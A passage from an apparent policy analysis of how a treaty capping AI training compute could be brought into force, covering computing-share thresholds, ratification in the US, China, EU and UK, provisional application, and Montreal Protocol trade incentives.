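Some lists still count eight missing states because they leave out Russia. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts eight, although it also reports that Russia revoked its ratification. Russia blamed the revocation on the United States' failure to ratify after the Senate's 1999 vote. According to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 35 of the listed states have ratified, which confirms that nine are missing.

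Ratifications by other states have not brought the treaty into force. Tonga signed and ratified on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and became the 179th state to ratify. If the negotiators had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which required 65 ratifications, the treaty would have entered into force within about five years, though without the United States or China.

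The treaty has had some effect even though it is not in force. Its signatories set up a commission that runs what the treaty's organisation calls a "globe-spanning verification system" (CTBTO, 2026). Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. But the right to inspect a suspected test site begins only when the treaty enters into force. When President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in late 2025, which both deny, the treaty's inspectors could not investigate on site.

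A long list of states that must ratify makes an agreement less likely to take effect. If each of 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying within a decade, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%, compared with about 90% for two states. In practice the decisions are linked, as Russia's revocation shows, and one government can use another's refusal as an excuse.

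### What a computing threshold would do

For AI, the natural measure of a state's share of the problem is its computing power. In May 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15% in China, leaving about 10% elsewhere.

A state has a veto whenever the threshold is higher than the combined share of all the other states. On these figures, the others have 25% without the United States, so any threshold above 25% gives the United States a veto. They have 85% without China, so any threshold above 85% gives China a veto too. The Paris Agreement's 55% threshold allowed it to take effect without any particular country, but the same threshold here would give the United States a veto. If enough small states ratified to meet any required number of ratifications, the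 treaty could also take effect for the United States without binding China, which the US government would be unlikely to accept.

The shares have since changed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% in other countries. The United States could now keep the agreement from taking effect if the threshold were above 28% of computing power, and China could do so if it were above 90%.

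| Threshold | Indispensable with shares of 75%, 15% and 10% | Indispensable with shares of 72%, 10% and 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No state | No state |
| 55% | United States | United States |
| 80% | United States | United States |
| 86% | United States and China | United States and some of the smaller holders, but not China |
| 92% | United States, China and some of the smaller holders | United States, China and some of the smaller holders |

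If negotiators had set the threshold at 86% in 2025 to ensure that China took part, it would no longer ensure this under the 2026 figures. They could raise it to 92%, but then any group of smaller holders with a combined share of more than 8% could block the treaty.

### Whose chips count

China's share of the world's AI hardware depends on how it is measured. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, because it relies more on less powerful chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. China alone could therefore stop the agreement from taking effect if the required share were above about 82%, 90% or 95%, depending on the measure.

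A country's share of the world's AI chips depends on whether they are counted by owner or by location. If an American company runs a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, its chips count towards the American share by ownership and the Emirati share by location. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, wherever their chips were. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find similar differences across the whole AI supply chain and caution that a company's headquarters or place of production does not prove that a government controls the activity. For a cap on training, location seems the better basis, since a government can inspect and shut down a building on its own territory. But a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad, and a count by location would credit that to the host country.

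Customs records are the main evidence of where chips go, and they can conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI has estimated, with wide uncertainty, that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If China's measured share were 10% and a third of that came from smuggled chips, leaving them out would reduce its share to about 7%.

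Such disputes would be awkward for Beijing. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as lower-bound estimates because so little is known about the country's computing infrastructure. China could claim a larger share to strengthen its bargaining position, but it would have to show other governments where the chips were. Technical checks on chip location might eventually help. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that US policymakers increasingly see them as a way to detect smuggling.

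The climate treaties avoided later arguments by fixing each country's share when governments adopted the text. An AI treaty could do the same with an annexed table and a reference date, but the table would soon be out of date. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A country that builds several large data centres after the reference date could become important without gaining any weight in the formula.

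Naming the United States and China in the clause would avoid most of these problems. Following the NPT's model, the clause could also require a modest number of other states, such as ten, so that the treaty would not start as a purely bilateral deal. Either power could block the treaty from taking effect, but a cap could hardly work unless both joined.

### Consenting without being bound alone

A minimum participation clause lets a government join a treaty on condition that enough others do. In the ten-state version of Barrett's model, a state that exercises restraint loses 2.5, and every state, itself included, gains 1. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten have ratified, a state loses nothing by ratifying early, because it is not bound until the rest have ratified too. The last state to decide gets 7.5 if it ratifies and 0 if it does not. It cannot stay out and still benefit from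 the other nine states' restraint.

This argument depends on a threat that may not be believable. If the tenth state refuses, the other nine are supposed to abandon the treaty and get 0. They could instead go ahead without that state and get 6.5 each (nine benefits of 1, minus the cost of 2.5). Nothing in international law prevents the nine from signing a short new agreement that puts the same rules into force among themselves. A state that expects this will refuse to ratify, because it gets 9 as the only outsider. Since every state would like to be that outsider, all ten may wait for the others to ratify.

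The threat is believable only in a small group. In the same example, two states would stop if a third refused, but three would carry on without a fourth. So among identical states, a clause requiring full participation cannot by itself secure a coalition larger than the three states that self-interest would sustain anyway.

In practice, going ahead without the missing state can be harder than the example assumes. A parliament that approved a treaty on the understanding that a rival would be bound might have to vote again to go ahead without it. The 35 listed states that have ratified the test-ban treaty could have brought it into force among themselves at any time, but in thirty years they have not. Most of them had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so they would gain little from a test ban that left out the United States and China. This fits the model, in which states stick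 to their threat when they would gain little by abandoning it.

The two leading AI powers are in a similar position. Neither would gain by observing the cap alone, so if one refused to ratify, the other would have strong reason to abandon the cap. A clause that requires both to ratify before the agreement takes effect is therefore credible. Requiring a third state, such as India, to ratify as well would be less effective, because if India refused, the other two would be tempted to go ahead without it.

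A participation clause cannot persuade a government to stop if it would rather race. If the United States still thinks it can win the race safely, it will not join. The clause then protects China from being bound alone, but the cap never takes effect.

### Shortening the wait

Slow ratification would weaken a cap on training even if every state were willing to join. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a capability that required 10^24 FLOP when a treaty opened for signature would require about 5.5 × 10^23 if the treaty took as long to enter into force as the Paris Agreement did, and about 5 × 10^20 if it took as long as the Kyoto Protocol. A cap on individual training runs would by then permit systems far more capable than the negotiators intended.

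Treaties themselves set part of the delay. The test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention each set a waiting period of 180 days between the last required ratification and entry into force, the Kyoto Protocol set 90 days, and the Paris Agreement set 30. Inspectors need time to prepare, but states joining an AI treaty could keep the waiting period short by setting up the inspectorate beforehand, as the test-ban states did with their monitoring network.

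Governments also lose time waiting for each other. If the clause names both the United States and China, neither would be bound first, but each might still wait for the other to act before depositing its instrument. They can avoid this by depositing their instruments together. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for the NPT on 5 March 1970, and the treaty entered into force that day. The United States and China jointly handed over their instruments for the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, which added their combined 38% of global emissions to the total counted toward the threshold and encouraged other states to hurry. The agreement entered into force two months later.

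States that do not want to wait for ratification can apply a treaty provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this for all or part of a treaty if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The best-known example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947. It was to enter into force only when governments accounting for 85% of its members' foreign trade had accepted it, which never happened. Governments applied it provisionally from January 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

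Provisional application can also start inspections quickly. Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013 and promised to apply the treaty at once instead of waiting the usual thirty days. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the treaty formally entered into force for Syria.

Under a cap on AI training, the states could provisionally apply the ban on the largest new training runs and the duty to register chip clusters from the day they signed. These obligations would be clearer and stricter than a signatory's duty under Article 18. The agreement could say that provisional application starts only when both powers have agreed to it, so that neither is bound alone.

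Obligations applied provisionally would be legally binding. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, never ratified it and applied it provisionally until 2009. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered it to pay the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion for breaching the treaty. But a state can normally end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, so the arrangement would last only as long as both powers wanted it to. The drafters could require several months' notice to give the other side time to respond.

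Some governments cannot agree to provisional application on their own authority. If a constitution requires a parliamentary vote before the state takes on such duties, provisional application may need the same national approval as ratification. In that case, signing the treaty would not bring the cap into effect.

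## Getting approval at home: the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom

A government that has signed a cap on AI training needs national approval before it can consent to be bound. It usually needs a domestic law as well, because the cap would restrict companies. Approval procedures differ widely. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty, while China's legislature approved the WAICO Agreement less than four months after the foreign minister signed it.

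### The US Senate's two-thirds vote

Article II of the US Constitution lets the president make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 are present, 67 must vote in favour. The steps are:

1. **Authority to sign.** The State Department authorises the negotiators under a procedure called Circular 175, which includes a legal opinion on the form the agreement should take.
2. **Submission.** The president sends the signed treaty to the Senate. There is no deadline, and a president who dislikes the treaty can simply keep it.
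3. **Committee.** The Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and votes on a resolution of advice and consent. Its chair can leave a treaty untouched for years.
4. **Floor vote.** A simple majority can attach conditions, but the resolution itself needs two-thirds.
5. **Ratification.** The president signs the instrument and deposits it, or decides not to.

A bill dies when a Congress ends, but a treaty stays with the committee. One labour convention has been waiting there since 1949.

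Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases that warm the climate, in October 2016. The US Senate approved it almost six years later, in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27. Most of the delay came before President Biden sent the amendment to the Senate in November 2021, and the Senate then took ten months to approve it.

### Why the chemical weapons treaty passed and the test ban failed

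The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban treaty both came before Republican Senates under President Clinton. Jesse Helms, who opposed both treaties, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee each time.

Clinton submitted the chemical weapons treaty to the Senate in November 1993. Supporters called off a vote in September 1996 because they expected to lose. Clinton then negotiated 28 conditions with Republican leaders. Chemical companies lobbied for the treaty, partly because its trade rules would have hurt them if the United States stayed out. On 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. Twenty-nine Republicans joined all 45 Democrats in voting for it.

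The test-ban treaty reached the Senate in September 1997, and Helms refused to hold hearings on it for two years. Democrats demanded a vote and got one at less than two weeks' notice. When they saw they would lose, they tried to postpone the vote, but some Republicans insisted on going ahead. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 48 to 51, with one senator answering "present". The treaty fell 19 votes short, and only four Republicans supported it.

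The chemical weapons treaty had a deadline, industry support and months of bargaining over conditions, all of which the test ban lacked. Opponents of the test ban argued that small explosions might escape detection and that the United States might one day need tests to keep its warheads reliable. Senators could raise similar objections to a cap on AI training, since better algorithms are hard to detect and the armed forces may want newer models. Leading AI developers would also have less to gain from a cap than chemical companies had from their treaty, although some might prefer a cap to an unrestricted race with Chinese rivals.

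### The Senate from January 2027

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44, according to *Mary Peltola projected to flip Alaska Senate seat, giving Democrats 56-44 majority* (Thomas, 2026). The 56 include two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 56 supported a treaty, it would still need 11 Republican votes. The Kigali Amendment won 21, so a treaty with business support could get that many. Republicans could also defeat a treaty on their own, with 34 of their 44 votes.

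The new majority can't approve a treaty that the president has not submitted. Trump opposes strict regulation of AI, so until January 2029 the White House is likely to be the first obstacle to a cap.

The Biden administration signed the Framework Convention in September 2024, but neither it nor the Trump administration is known to have sent the treaty to the Senate. Trump does not seem to have withdrawn the signature either, as the American entry under renunciations in the Dutch Treaty Database was blank in October 2026. The United States therefore remains a signatory, with a signatory's limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention.

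### American agreements that avoid the two-thirds vote

Most US international agreements are not treaties in the sense of Article II, although they are equally binding under international law. Congress can authorise an agreement by ordinary statute, before or after the president signs it; this is called a congressional-executive agreement. The president can also make a sole executive agreement, based on the president's own constitutional powers.

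| Route | Approval needed | Republican senators needed if all 56 Democrats agree | Can it bind private AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | 11 | Yes, normally with an implementing statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A statute passed by both houses and signed by the president | 4 | Yes, and the same statute can contain the penalties |
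| Sole executive agreement | None from Congress | None | Not by itself |

The figure of four comes from the Senate's rules on debate, under which most legislation needs 60 votes to advance, according to GZERO Media's *Republicans regain control of the Senate*. The difference between 60 and 67 votes can decide the outcome. In December 2012, a UN treaty on the rights of disabled people failed despite a vote of 61 to 38 in favor, which would have been enough to advance it as a statute.

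Congress has approved limits on weapons by statute before. In 1972 both houses approved the first Soviet–American agreement on offensive missiles by joint resolution. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act still permits this. It allows the government to limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only by treaty or with authority from Congress. But when the Senate later approved other arms control treaties, it declared that such limits should go through its two-thirds vote. Some constitutional scholars agree, and opponents of a cap on commercial training runs would raise the point. However, such a cap looks more like trade or environmental regulation than arms control, which would strengthen the case for a statute.

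A sole executive agreement is fast, but it can't give a president the power to stop a private company. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) it held that a president acting alone could not turn an international obligation into domestic law. A president would therefore need an existing statute to stop a company. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, but his order prohibited nothing, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Executive agreements suit channels for communicating about incidents, exchanges of information, and obligations that American law already meets. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in November 2013, less than a month after it opened for signature.

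Congress has to act on a binding cap whichever form the agreement takes. The congressional-executive route needs fewer senators than a treaty and lets Congress approve the agreement and provide for its enforcement in one vote. But it also needs the House's approval, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

### China: the Standing Committee and the State Council

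In China, the State Council, which is the central government, negotiates and concludes treaties and important agreements. Under Article 67 of the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that meets roughly every two months, decides whether to ratify them. A 1990 law on treaty procedure divides this work between the two bodies.

| Kind of agreement | Who approves it |
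|---|---|
| Peace, friendship and other political treaties | Standing Committee |
| Borders, extradition and judicial assistance | Standing Committee |
| Agreements that differ from existing Chinese law | Standing Committee |
| Agreements whose parties have made them subject to ratification | Standing Committee |
| Other agreements that require approval under their own terms or State Council rules | State Council |
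| Multilateral treaties that China joins by "acceptance" | State Council |
| Agreements that need neither ratification nor approval | None; the ministry normally files them for the record |

When China wants to accede to a treaty it did not sign, the Standing Committee decides if the treaty is of a kind that would have needed its ratification had China signed. The State Council decides in all other cases. Chinese law calls ratification by the Standing Committee *pizhun* and approval by the State Council *hezhun*.

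A cap on AI training could count as a political treaty, and it would probably differ from existing Chinese law. Negotiators can ensure that the agreement goes to the Standing Committee by writing that it is "subject to ratification". They might prefer this because a public vote would make it harder for Beijing to treat the cap later as a minor administrative matter.

In China, the responsible ministry and the foreign ministry submit the signed text to the State Council, which reviews it and sends it to the Standing Committee. If the Committee approves, the president signs the instrument, the foreign minister countersigns, and the foreign ministry deposits it. Rules the State Council issued in 2022 set out in more detail how ministries prepare and review treaties. Under the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, a treaty may not conflict with the constitution.

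The Standing Committee approved the WAICO Agreement 113 days after signature. It voted on the agreement in the same closing meeting as a law on cross-border corruption and a revised water law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xi signed six presidential orders in connection with that meeting, none of them on the agreement. An instrument of ratification is a different document from a presidential order, so the lack of an order proves little about whether an instrument was signed.

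Four months is close to the fastest approval that China can be expected to give. China had proposed the organisation and was hosting it, and a commentary in Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), boasted that it had responded as quickly as it could. The Arms Trade Treaty is a better guide for an agreement that China did not design. Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced in September 2019 that the domestic procedure had begun, and China deposited its accession over nine months later, in July 2020.

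The Standing Committee is not known to have voted down a treaty. The Communist Party leadership controls what reaches it, so China refuses a treaty by delaying it. China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, and the government later said it had sent the treaty to the legislature, but the legislature has not approved it. Foreign governments trying to predict whether China will ratify a cap should therefore watch whether the leadership puts it on the agenda, rather than the size of the vote.

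### The EU: Article 218 and the Framework Convention

The EU consents to treaties under Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). The Commission recommends opening negotiations. The Council, where ministers from the 27 member states vote, authorises the negotiations and later the signature. The Council then gives the EU's internal approval by adopting a decision "concluding" the agreement. It must first obtain the European Parliament's consent if the agreement covers a field in which Parliament helps make ordinary EU law, such as the internal market.

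The Framework Convention went through all these steps. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 August 2022 | Commission recommends opening negotiations |
| 28 August 2024 | Council authorises signature |
| 5 September 2024 | EU signs |
| 3 June 2025 | Commission proposes conclusion |
| 29 July 2025 | Council requests Parliament's consent |
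| 27 January 2026 | Parliament's committees approve, 77 to 19 with 8 abstentions |
| 11 March 2026 | Parliament consents |
| 21 April 2026 | Council concludes the Convention |
| 15 May 2026 | EU ratifies |

The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified the treaty 20 months after signing it. The Commission took nine of those months to propose that the EU conclude the treaty, although it added little to the AI Act. A treaty with new prohibitions would be unlikely to move faster without political pressure.

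Either the Council or Parliament can stop an agreement. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany have about a third of the population, so they could block a decision with two mid-sized states. Parliament decides by a majority of votes cast and can only accept or reject the text, as EU Monitor's *Agreement procedure (ACC)* explains. It usually accepts, and it also recently approved the UN cybercrime convention by 497 votes to 91, with 46 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. But in 2012 it rejected ACTA, an anti-counterfeiting treaty that the EU had already signed, by 478 votes to 39.

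A member state or an EU institution can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds that it isn't, the agreement can't enter into force for the EU unless it or the treaties are amended. In November 2014, the European Parliament asked for an opinion on an agreement with Canada about airline passengers' data. The Court found the agreement incompatible in July 2017, so the negotiators had to start again.

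The hardest question for a cap on training is whether the EU could join alone. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* confirms that "only the Union should become a party" to the Framework Convention, because the convention overlaps with the AI Act. Under the same decision, national security remains with the member states, and the Commission must take no position on it in the treaty's meetings. The decision calls for a fresh assessment for each future AI agreement.

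A cap that covered military or intelligence systems would enter an area that the member states reserve for themselves. It might then become a mixed agreement, which the EU and all 27 states have to ratify. The Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the signing of CETA, a mixed trade agreement with Canada, in October 2016, and several member states still had not ratified it in 2025. If governments treated the cap as foreign and security policy instead, Parliament would have no vote, but a single government could block the cap because the Council would have to agree unanimously, according to EU Monitor's *International agreement*.

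The Council left open one way for member states to join the Framework Convention. If the EU does not get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties, the Commission should propose that the member states accede alongside the EU. But the Conference will adopt its voting rules only after the treaty enters into force, so these accessions would come too late to help bring it into force.

### The United Kingdom: 21 sitting days

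In the United Kingdom the government ratifies treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives Parliament a chance to object. A minister must lay the treaty before Parliament and wait 21 days, counting only days when both Houses sit. If neither House resolves against ratification in that time, the government may ratify. This takes five or six weeks in term, and much longer if there is a recess.

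The two Houses have unequal powers. If the Lords object, the minister can explain in writing why the treaty should be ratified and then ratify it. If the Commons object, the minister can give the same explanation, but a new period of 21 sitting days begins and the Commons can object again, in principle indefinitely.

In practice the procedure is weak. Parliament cannot amend the treaty, and the Act does not guarantee a debate or a vote. The government controls most of the Commons' timetable, so opponents may never be able to propose a resolution. A minister can also skip the waiting period in "exceptional" cases. The Act does not apply to political declarations or, generally, to decisions made under an existing treaty. If a council like the one in the MIRI draft lowered the computing threshold after ratification, the government would not have to bring the new figure to Parliament under this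 Act.

In January 2024 the Lords voted 214 to 171 to delay ratification of an asylum treaty with Rwanda. The government ratified it in April, less than five months after signing it.

Parliament has more power over domestic law. A treaty does not change anyone's rights or duties in the United Kingdom until Parliament legislates, and governments normally get the legislation passed before they ratify. The United Kingdom signed its accession to the trans-Pacific trade agreement in July 2023, passed an act for it in March 2024 and ratified in May 2024. It was slower with the 2023 treaty on marine life in the high seas. The government signed in September 2023 and laid the treaty before Parliament the next month, but did not introduce the necessary bill until September 2025.

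### Laws that make companies obey

A treaty to cap AI training would oblige the United States or China to control its developers. To do that, a government needs the power to license data centres, enter buildings, demand records and punish violations. Lawyers call the law that provides these powers implementing legislation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required something similar for chemical plants. China issued its regulations in December 1995 and ratified in April 1997. The United Kingdom passed an act in April 1996 and ratified the following month. The United States ratified in April 1997 but did not pass its law until October 1998. Inspectors did not visit an American commercial chemical plant until May 2000, and for three years other parties accepted inspections that the United States did not. A rival would be unlikely to tolerate such a gap under an AI cap. The United States could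 avoid it by legislating first, as it did for the Kigali Amendment, when Congress passed the domestic limits in December 2020, almost two years before the Senate voted on ratification.

Legislators can also undo part of what negotiators agreed. The American chemical weapons law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Congress could add similar clauses to an AI law, for example to keep inspectors out of a data centre also used for military work, and China would probably copy those clauses.

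Domestic law may also be too slow for the MIRI draft's emergency changes to the computing limits, which last only thirty days unless the council confirms them. In 2006 a US appeals court held that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. An American agency would need power from Congress to turn a new threshold into a domestic rule, and such rules normally take at least a month to come into effect. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission adjust the Act's threshold, but the European Parliament and the EU Council have three months to object. An emergency limit could therefore expire before it bound any developer in the United States or the EU. To prevent this, the implementing laws would have to let officials apply a new limit immediately, subject to later review. China's State Council could do this by amending its own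 regulations.

EU law helps with enforcement because agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states and rank above its regulations and directives, as the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council* explains. The AI Act would therefore have to comply with the cap. But it does not prohibit training runs based on their size, so Parliament and the Council would probably need to pass a new regulation to enforce the cap. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

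### Why governments sign and never ratify

Signing a treaty is easy, and different people often control the later steps. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol was such a treaty, but the Clinton administration signed it in November 1998 and never submitted it to the Senate. Signing allowed the administration to support the agreement abroad and leave the fight over ratification to a successor, who then rejected the treaty.

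China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in October 1998 but has not ratified it. Its leaders gained some goodwill by signing and kept control over when to ratify. In the EU, member governments in the Council wanted the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), but the European Parliament did not. The United Kingdom signed a Council of Europe convention on violence against women in 2012 but did not ratify it until 2022, because it first had to extend its criminal law to offences committed abroad.

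Governments may also sign and wait to see what others do, which is sensible if early ratification would bind them alone. Weak obligations do not guarantee quick ratification either, since ministers have little reason to find time for a treaty that changes little. When the United Kingdom signed the Framework Convention, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported commentators' complaints that the treaty lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes. Two years later, neither the United Kingdom nor the United States had ratified it.

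Other governments should therefore discount an American signature on a cap unless the votes to approve it already seem likely. Involving senators early is one way to win those votes. In 1985 the Senate set up an observer group whose members travelled to the arms control talks in Geneva, and in 1988 it approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. The president could also ask Congress for a statute that authorises a cap in advance and sets out its terms. Other countries' negotiators would then know what Congress would accept.

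### The four procedures compared

The durations below run from signature and assume a government that wants to ratify.

| | United States | China | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Constitution, Article II; or a statute | Constitution, Articles 67 and 81; treaty law of 1990 | Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Article 218 | Royal prerogative; act of 2010 |
| Main approval | Two-thirds of senators present; or both houses | Standing Committee or State Council | Council, usually with Parliament's consent | 21 sitting days without an objection |
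| Who can block | President, committee chair, 34 senators; the House on the domestic law | Party leadership | Commission, a Council minority, Parliament, Court of Justice | Government, House of Commons; the Lords can delay |
| Recent example | Kigali Amendment: 10 months in the Senate, 6 years in all | WAICO Agreement: under 4 months to approval | Framework Convention: 20 months | Trans-Pacific trade agreement: 10 months |
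| Realistic duration for a cap | 1 to 4 years | 4 to 12 months | 18 to 24 months; longer if all members must ratify | 9 to 24 months |

### A sample timetable

Suppose all four sign a cap on the same day, after a new American president has taken office and made the cap a priority. The president chooses the Senate route, and the EU can join without its member states. Bold type marks the step most likely to fail in each column.

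| Months after signature | United States | China | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | President sends the treaty to the Senate and a bill to both houses | **Leadership decides whether to put the treaty forward** | Commission proposes conclusion and a new regulation; **Council settles whether the EU can join alone** | Government introduces a bill |
| 4–8 | Committee hearings and bargaining over conditions | Standing Committee votes; State Council issues regulations | Council requests consent; Parliament's committees examine the text | **Both Houses debate the bill** |
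| 9–12 | **Senate votes, with 67 needed if all are present** | Instrument ready | Parliament votes; Council concludes | Bill becomes law; 21 sitting days pass |
| 13–15 | Both houses pass the bill | Waits for the United States | Parliament and Council finish the regulation | Ratifies |
| 15 | Deposits together with China | Deposits together with the United States | Ratifies | Already ratified |

This schedule is optimistic, especially for the EU regulation. Even so, with computing needs falling threefold a year, the cap would be about four times too loose after fifteen months. If the United States took as long as it did to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, a little over four years, the cap would be about a hundred times too loose, and the treaty would need a new threshold before it took effect.

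The order of the American steps also matters to China. If the Senate approved the treaty in month 12 but the House then rejected the bill, the president could still legally ratify, and the United States would be obliged to China to keep to a cap that it could not fully enforce on its own companies. China would do better to hold back its instrument of ratification until the bill had passed. A congressional-executive agreement would avoid that wait, because one statute would both approve the cap and give the president power to enforce it.

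## Rewards for joining and costs of staying out

A treaty can persuade a holdout to join by rewarding members or penalizing states that stay out. In the ten-state version of Barrett's model, a state gains 1.5 by leaving any coalition that would carry on without it. A penalty slightly above 1.5 on every outsider would therefore keep all ten states in. If unrestrained states can also take markets and influence from restrained ones, the gain from leaving rises to 5.1, and the penalty has to rise with it. The treaties on ozone and chemical weapons penalized outsiders through trade. Several proposals for AI would do so through the supply of chips.

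### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban, delay and fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in refrigerators and aerosols and to clean electronics. A country that kept using them would still have benefited from the ozone protection that others paid for, so the founders made staying out costly.

According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), parties had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. By May 1993, parties that had accepted a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, also had to stop importing those products from non-parties. The treaty raised the possibility of a wider ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have affected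 much of the electronics industry. Exporters outside the treaty had faced that threat for six years by 1993, when the treaty's technical experts advised against the ban because CFCs used to clean a circuit board left no detectable trace.

The trade ban did not apply to a non-party that could show it was keeping to the limits. An AI treaty could include the same exemption to let Taiwan keep trading under inspection.

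Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year got ten extra years to comply. Under the schedule in force by 1997, rich countries had to give up CFCs by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning what a developing country spent beyond what it would have spent anyway. Richer countries contributed $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover the entry of India and China, and then a little over $1 billion for the next six years. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the fund's committee. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group.

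### How much each term contributed

The Protocol had 163 parties by 1997 and later gained every member of the United Nations. The order in which countries joined suggests why. The original text contained the trade ban and the ten-year delay, but few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before the parties agreed on the fund. India and China had said they would join only if they received enough money. Their entry shrank the market outside the treaty, which made the trade ban a bigger threat to the countries still outside.

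South Korea is the best example of the trade ban influencing a country. Its factories made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected adapting to cost much more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty put its main markets in the United States and Europe at risk. It joined in 1992. The OECD lists several other reasons for joining, including public concern and the development of substitutes, and concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the treaty's different terms.

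Statistical studies give more reason to doubt that the trade ban was decisive. If it had been, countries should have followed their main trading partners into the treaty to avoid losing those markets. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, found little evidence of this. They also rejected free riding as the reason some countries had not ratified, and concluded that most had acted without regard to what others did. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and tastes explained most of the differences in how far countries cut CFC emissions in the late 1980s, which fits countries acting purely in their own interest. But those cuts came before the import ban began, so they are weak evidence about Korea or other late joiners.

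Later ratifications, however, suggest that trade pressure had some effect. When the parties add chemicals by amendment, a country that has not ratified the amendment counts as a non-party for trade in those chemicals. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, found that countries ratified the amendments faster after they signed regional trade agreements, especially agreements with ozone clauses. They also note a shortage of rigorous studies of the Protocol's effects. Overall, the evidence suggests that trade pressure hurried countries that had no strong objection, while India and China held out for money.

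The delay allowed use of the main CFCs and halons to keep growing. Between 1986 and 1994, it rose by 95% in China and nearly tripled in India. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that the grace period made the agreement less stable. A grace period would do more harm in an AI treaty, because a state with ten extra years could train the systems that the treaty is meant to prevent. Giving states extra time to register chips or pass domestic laws would be safer.

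The United States joined for reasons other than these terms. It had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978 and wanted other countries to adopt controls too. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, announced that it could sell substitutes in large quantities within five years, given the right incentives.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and American exporters

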